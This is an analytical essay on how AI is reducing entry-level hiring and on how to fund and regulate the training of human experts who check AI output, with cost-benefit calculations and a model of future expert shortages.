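Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, to track employment among workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

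Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them, and the declines are largest where people use AI to replace tasks. The models predict this pattern. In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports large declines among young software developers and faint signs of similar declines among workers up to 34. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

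Whether AI caused this is less clear. Harker points out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed. The Stanford researchers reply that the most exposed jobs are not generally the most sensitive to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

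Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In an earlier update, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and the Stanford lab thinks other factors probably drove the earlier declines. AI may well explain part of the later decline, but nobody yet knows how much.

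In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey to compare graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no significant rise, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking. This result and the payroll data can both be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is employed, though she isn't learning to program. Most of the gap in the payroll data had also opened by summer 2025, so comparing 2026 with recent years would miss much of it.

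Research assistants in economics are an informative case because they clean data and write code, which AI does well. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, had AI systems read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a job that might once have gone to an assistant. The share of papers thanking an assistant fell only from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. Papers appear long after the work for them begins, so the effects of the newest tools may not show up yet.

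Job counts can also miss changes in what juniors learn at work, which matter most for training. HEPI's *AI is raising the first rung* (2026) reports a survey of 144 British employers in which 43% said that entry-level roles had already changed because of AI without any formal redesign. Juniors in these roles still appear in payroll data as usual, whether or not they are learning what their predecessors learned.

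### Who could pay instead

A government could pay firms to train juniors. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, already helps teaching hospitals pay for residents. At $65 an hour, the firm in the example would need $96,000 a year for each junior. Zhang shows that a payment made during the training works even if the manager cares only about this year, while one made after the junior qualifies has to be larger the less the manager cares about the future. The government also has to verify the training, because a firm paid just for hiring juniors could give them nothing useful to do.

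A levy takes money from all large employers and returns it to those that train, so a firm that only poaches trained staff still contributes. Britain has had one since 2017, at 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. A levy shares the cost fairly but has the same verification problem, since firms can relabel courses they would have run anyway. Governments also change what the money can be spent on. In January 2026 England stopped funding new master's-level apprenticeships, including those for solicitors, for most people aged 22 or over.

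Contracts can make trainees pay for their training. A trainee might agree to stay for several years at reduced pay, or to repay part of the cost if she leaves. Such contracts address poaching directly and need no public money, but they can trap people in bad jobs, and a firm has less reason to teach trainees well if they can't easily leave. In January 2026, California began banning most new contracts that make departing workers repay training costs, with an exception for approved apprenticeships. A similar exception elsewhere would be sensible if an independent body inspected the training.

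Licensing rules can require unaided work or an error-catching test before anyone may practise. These rules bind every firm equally, and although a rival can still poach a trained lawyer, it can't use someone untrained instead. But the rules don't fund the training, so if firms won't pay for training posts, strict rules lead to fewer lawyers and higher fees. Requiring a test without AI would probably cost less than requiring years of unaided work, and Yao suggests that people might change how they practise if they expected such a test.

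Zhang's preferred solution is a residency run by a university. The university enrols graduates, supervises them as they do routine work for sponsoring firms, and charges the firms for the results. The graduates pay tuition, which they can fund with student loans. Because tuition isn't a wage, this avoids the floor on junior pay. Accreditation would show that the training was real. In the abstract, Zhang presents universities as best placed to solve the problem and says that the usual corrections aimed at firms fail when managers are short-sighted. The introduction is more even-handed. There, Zhang accepts that verified subsidies paid at the time of training can work, and that lending directly to apprentices, where possible, would restore the efficient result.

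As AI gets cheaper, the resident's work earns less and she has to borrow more to train. At $65 an hour, her work would cover the $80,000 a year for supervision and overheads and leave her $24,000. If she needed $50,000 a year to live on, she would borrow $26,000 a year, or $78,000 over three years. At $13 an hour, her work wouldn't cover the supervision, and she would borrow about $328,000 over the three years. She would also bear the risk that AI learned to do a senior's job before she had repaid the loan. Neither Zhang's university nor any other lender can remove that risk, though a government could share it by tying repayments to income.

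A firm can also act alone. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work unaided on some of the tasks that AI can't yet handle, and the firm accepts lower quality for now. The paper concedes that its model may overstate the cost, because it can't represent an AI tool that gives juniors hints but lets them solve the problem. Ide's other suggestion, a tax on tools that automate entry-level work, seems the hardest to get right, because officials would have to know which tasks teach something, and even firms often don't know.

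### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating the people who oversee AI. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its limits and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They cover systems such as those that screen job applicants and those in many medical devices, but not most lease summaries or most code.

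The Act doesn't say how anyone should measure competence. It separately requires staff to have enough "AI literacy", but that is a weak safeguard against errors, since physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled in the trial Sánchez described. Similarly, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to understand what their AI tools can and can't do, and to verify the output to a degree that suits the task. A lawyer who searches for "change of control" and finds nothing could sincerely believe she has verified the output enough.

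Rules on professional training mostly require a set amount of time or number of cases. A future solicitor in England and Wales needs two years of qualifying work experience, and an American resident in general surgery must take part in at least 850 major operations. Counting time or cases made sense when doing a case meant thinking it through. If AI proposes the diagnosis or writes the draft, trainees can reach the same total with much less practice, so regulators would need to specify how much of the work they do themselves.

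A regulator could go further and require people who check AI output in hospitals to retrain if they miss too many planted errors, as European airport screeners must if they miss too many planted threats. The regulator should also count false alarms.

### If AI can check AI

This spending may be unnecessary. AI reviewers are cheap, don't get bored, and are improving much faster than people do. A lawyer who begins training now might become a good checker in 2033, but by then AI could be far better at finding errors than she will ever be, and her checking might add little.

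Calculators are a precedent for giving up a skill without harm. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that most pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was children of about nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use, which is a small reason for caution about giving beginners the tool too early. Spreadsheets later replaced much clerical arithmetic, and Ide notes that they created new work for junior analysts, including auditing complicated formulas.

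But a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. Its user has to choose the right sum and type it correctly, and a rough estimate will catch many slips. An AI summary of a lease can be wrong even when the lease is complete and the instruction is clear. If AI becomes as reliable at summarising leases as calculators are at division, firms should stop training people to check the summaries. But they would need evidence of that reliability, and it has to be collected by someone who can recognise errors.

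Adding a second AI system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

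Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 summaries, and an AI reviewer catches 90 of them. A second AI reviewer that also catches 90% of errors would leave only one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, but might leave eight if it tended to miss the same errors. A person who caught only half of the remaining ten would leave five, so she would be more useful than a reviewer that left eight, even though she is much worse overall. This advantage depends on her missing different errors from the ones the first reviewer misses. The first-year lawyer searched for the same phrase an AI system might have searched for, so she would have added nothing.

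Mathematical proof avoids this problem in software. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. These proofs remove the need for a great deal of checking, and for the properties proved they are far more reliable than any human reviewer.

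A proof establishes only the property someone stated, under the stated conditions. One of these results, for a library used with RISC-V chips, is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That doesn't show the programs do what their users want.

An AI system could correctly prove that the code for moving customer records to an archive logs every cancelled copy, but the code would still delete records. The proof needs to show that the code never deletes an original until the archive holds a complete copy. Somebody has to think of that requirement and notice if the formal statement defines "complete" wrongly. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that a developer who can't read, write and debug code can't specify what "correct" means in enough detail.

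AI can also suggest properties to prove, and judging a one-page list of them takes much less time than reading ten thousand lines of code. So proofs may greatly reduce the number of people a company needs to check software, while making the judgment of those who remain more important. Proofs help less in law and medicine, where nobody can state formally what makes a clause wise or a diagnosis right.

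### When a trained checker is worth the cost

Training a checker is worth paying for if the harm she prevents, beyond what other safeguards would have prevented, exceeds the cost of the training:

outputs reviewed × share still faulty × extra share caught × harm per error > cost of training

Both sides have to cover the same period, such as a year. "Still faulty" means faulty after any AI review and automatic tests. The "extra share caught" is the share of faults the trained checker catches minus the share caught by whoever would otherwise have done the review.

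To continue the invented example, suppose the lawyer reviews 5,000 summaries a year and 10 are still wrong when they reach her. Training raises the share she catches from 30% to 60%, and each error she misses costs $20,000. The firm spreads its $288,000 over the ten years she works as a checker.

| Case | Extra errors caught per year | Harm avoided per year | Training cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
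| Starting case | 3 | $60,000 | $28,800 |
| Better AI leaves only 1 error a year | 0.3 | $6,000 | $28,800 |
| Better AI leaves 1 error a year, but each costs $2 million | 0.3 | $600,000 | $28,800 |
| Starting case, but AI replaces her after two years | 3 | $60,000 | $144,000 |

Whether the training is worth paying for depends heavily on how much harm an error does and how long the trainee's skill remains useful. In the starting case, she has to work for nearly five years before the training pays for itself. Better AI weakens the case for training her to check ordinary leases, but training may still be worthwhile where a single missed error could ruin a company or kill a patient.

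The 30-point improvement is the least certain number. No trial has measured how much a training programme adds, and the nearest figure is the gap of about 26 points between the most and least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study when the advice was wrong. However, counting the whole $288,000 as a cost of checking overstates that cost, because the firm also gets a lawyer who can advise clients.

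Training her on practice cases would be cheaper. A hundred hours would cost about $12,500 at her hourly cost of $125, plus the cost of preparing the cases. This would be worth paying for, even in the table's second row, if it produced the same improvement and the improvement lasted ten years. It wouldn't be if she needed another hundred hours every year because AI systems and their errors kept changing.

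A firm may also underestimate the harm in this calculation. It will count what it expects to lose through lawsuits, refunds and damage to its reputation, but some of the harm falls on clients or patients who never discover the error. Training can therefore be worth paying for overall and still be a bad investment for the firm. Stricter liability would bring the firm's losses closer to the total harm, and it would also give firms a reason to find out whether their checkers catch errors.

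### How few experts might be enough

A profession may not need many expert checkers, because they can audit a random sample instead of reading everything, investigate complaints, and decide which properties a system has to satisfy. An expert who discovers a new kind of error can also report it to the developer, who can correct the system for everyone. One good checker at an AI company might prevent more harm than a thousand who each review one firm's documents.

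Suppose a profession has 100,000 experts who each work for 30 years after qualifying, so it needs about 3,300 new ones a year. If AI reduced the total number of experts needed to 10,000, about 330 new ones a year would be enough. But nobody can tell which 22-year-olds will become outstanding checkers. If only one trainee in four did, the profession would have to train about 1,300 a year. It would also want experts in every specialty, and some who had learned from different teachers and AI systems, so that they wouldn't all miss the same errors.

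If the profession trains too few people, the shortage takes years to appear. Suppose it still needs 100,000 experts, training takes seven years, and firms halve their intake today. For the first seven years, just as many people qualify as before, because they were already in training. After ten years, the profession still has 95,000 experts. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a conceptual paper without new data, Rohde (2026) calls this stage "capability masking", because the AI system's steady output hides the loss of skill.

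By year 17 the number of experts is down to about 83,000. If firms then restore the old intake, the new trainees won't qualify until year 24, when only about 72,000 experts remain. Rising pay for seniors would probably make firms react sooner, as Zhang's model predicts, but trainees would still need seven years to qualify. Restoring the old intake would only stop the decline, so to get back to 100,000 the profession would have to train more people than it ever did before, with 28% fewer experts to teach them.
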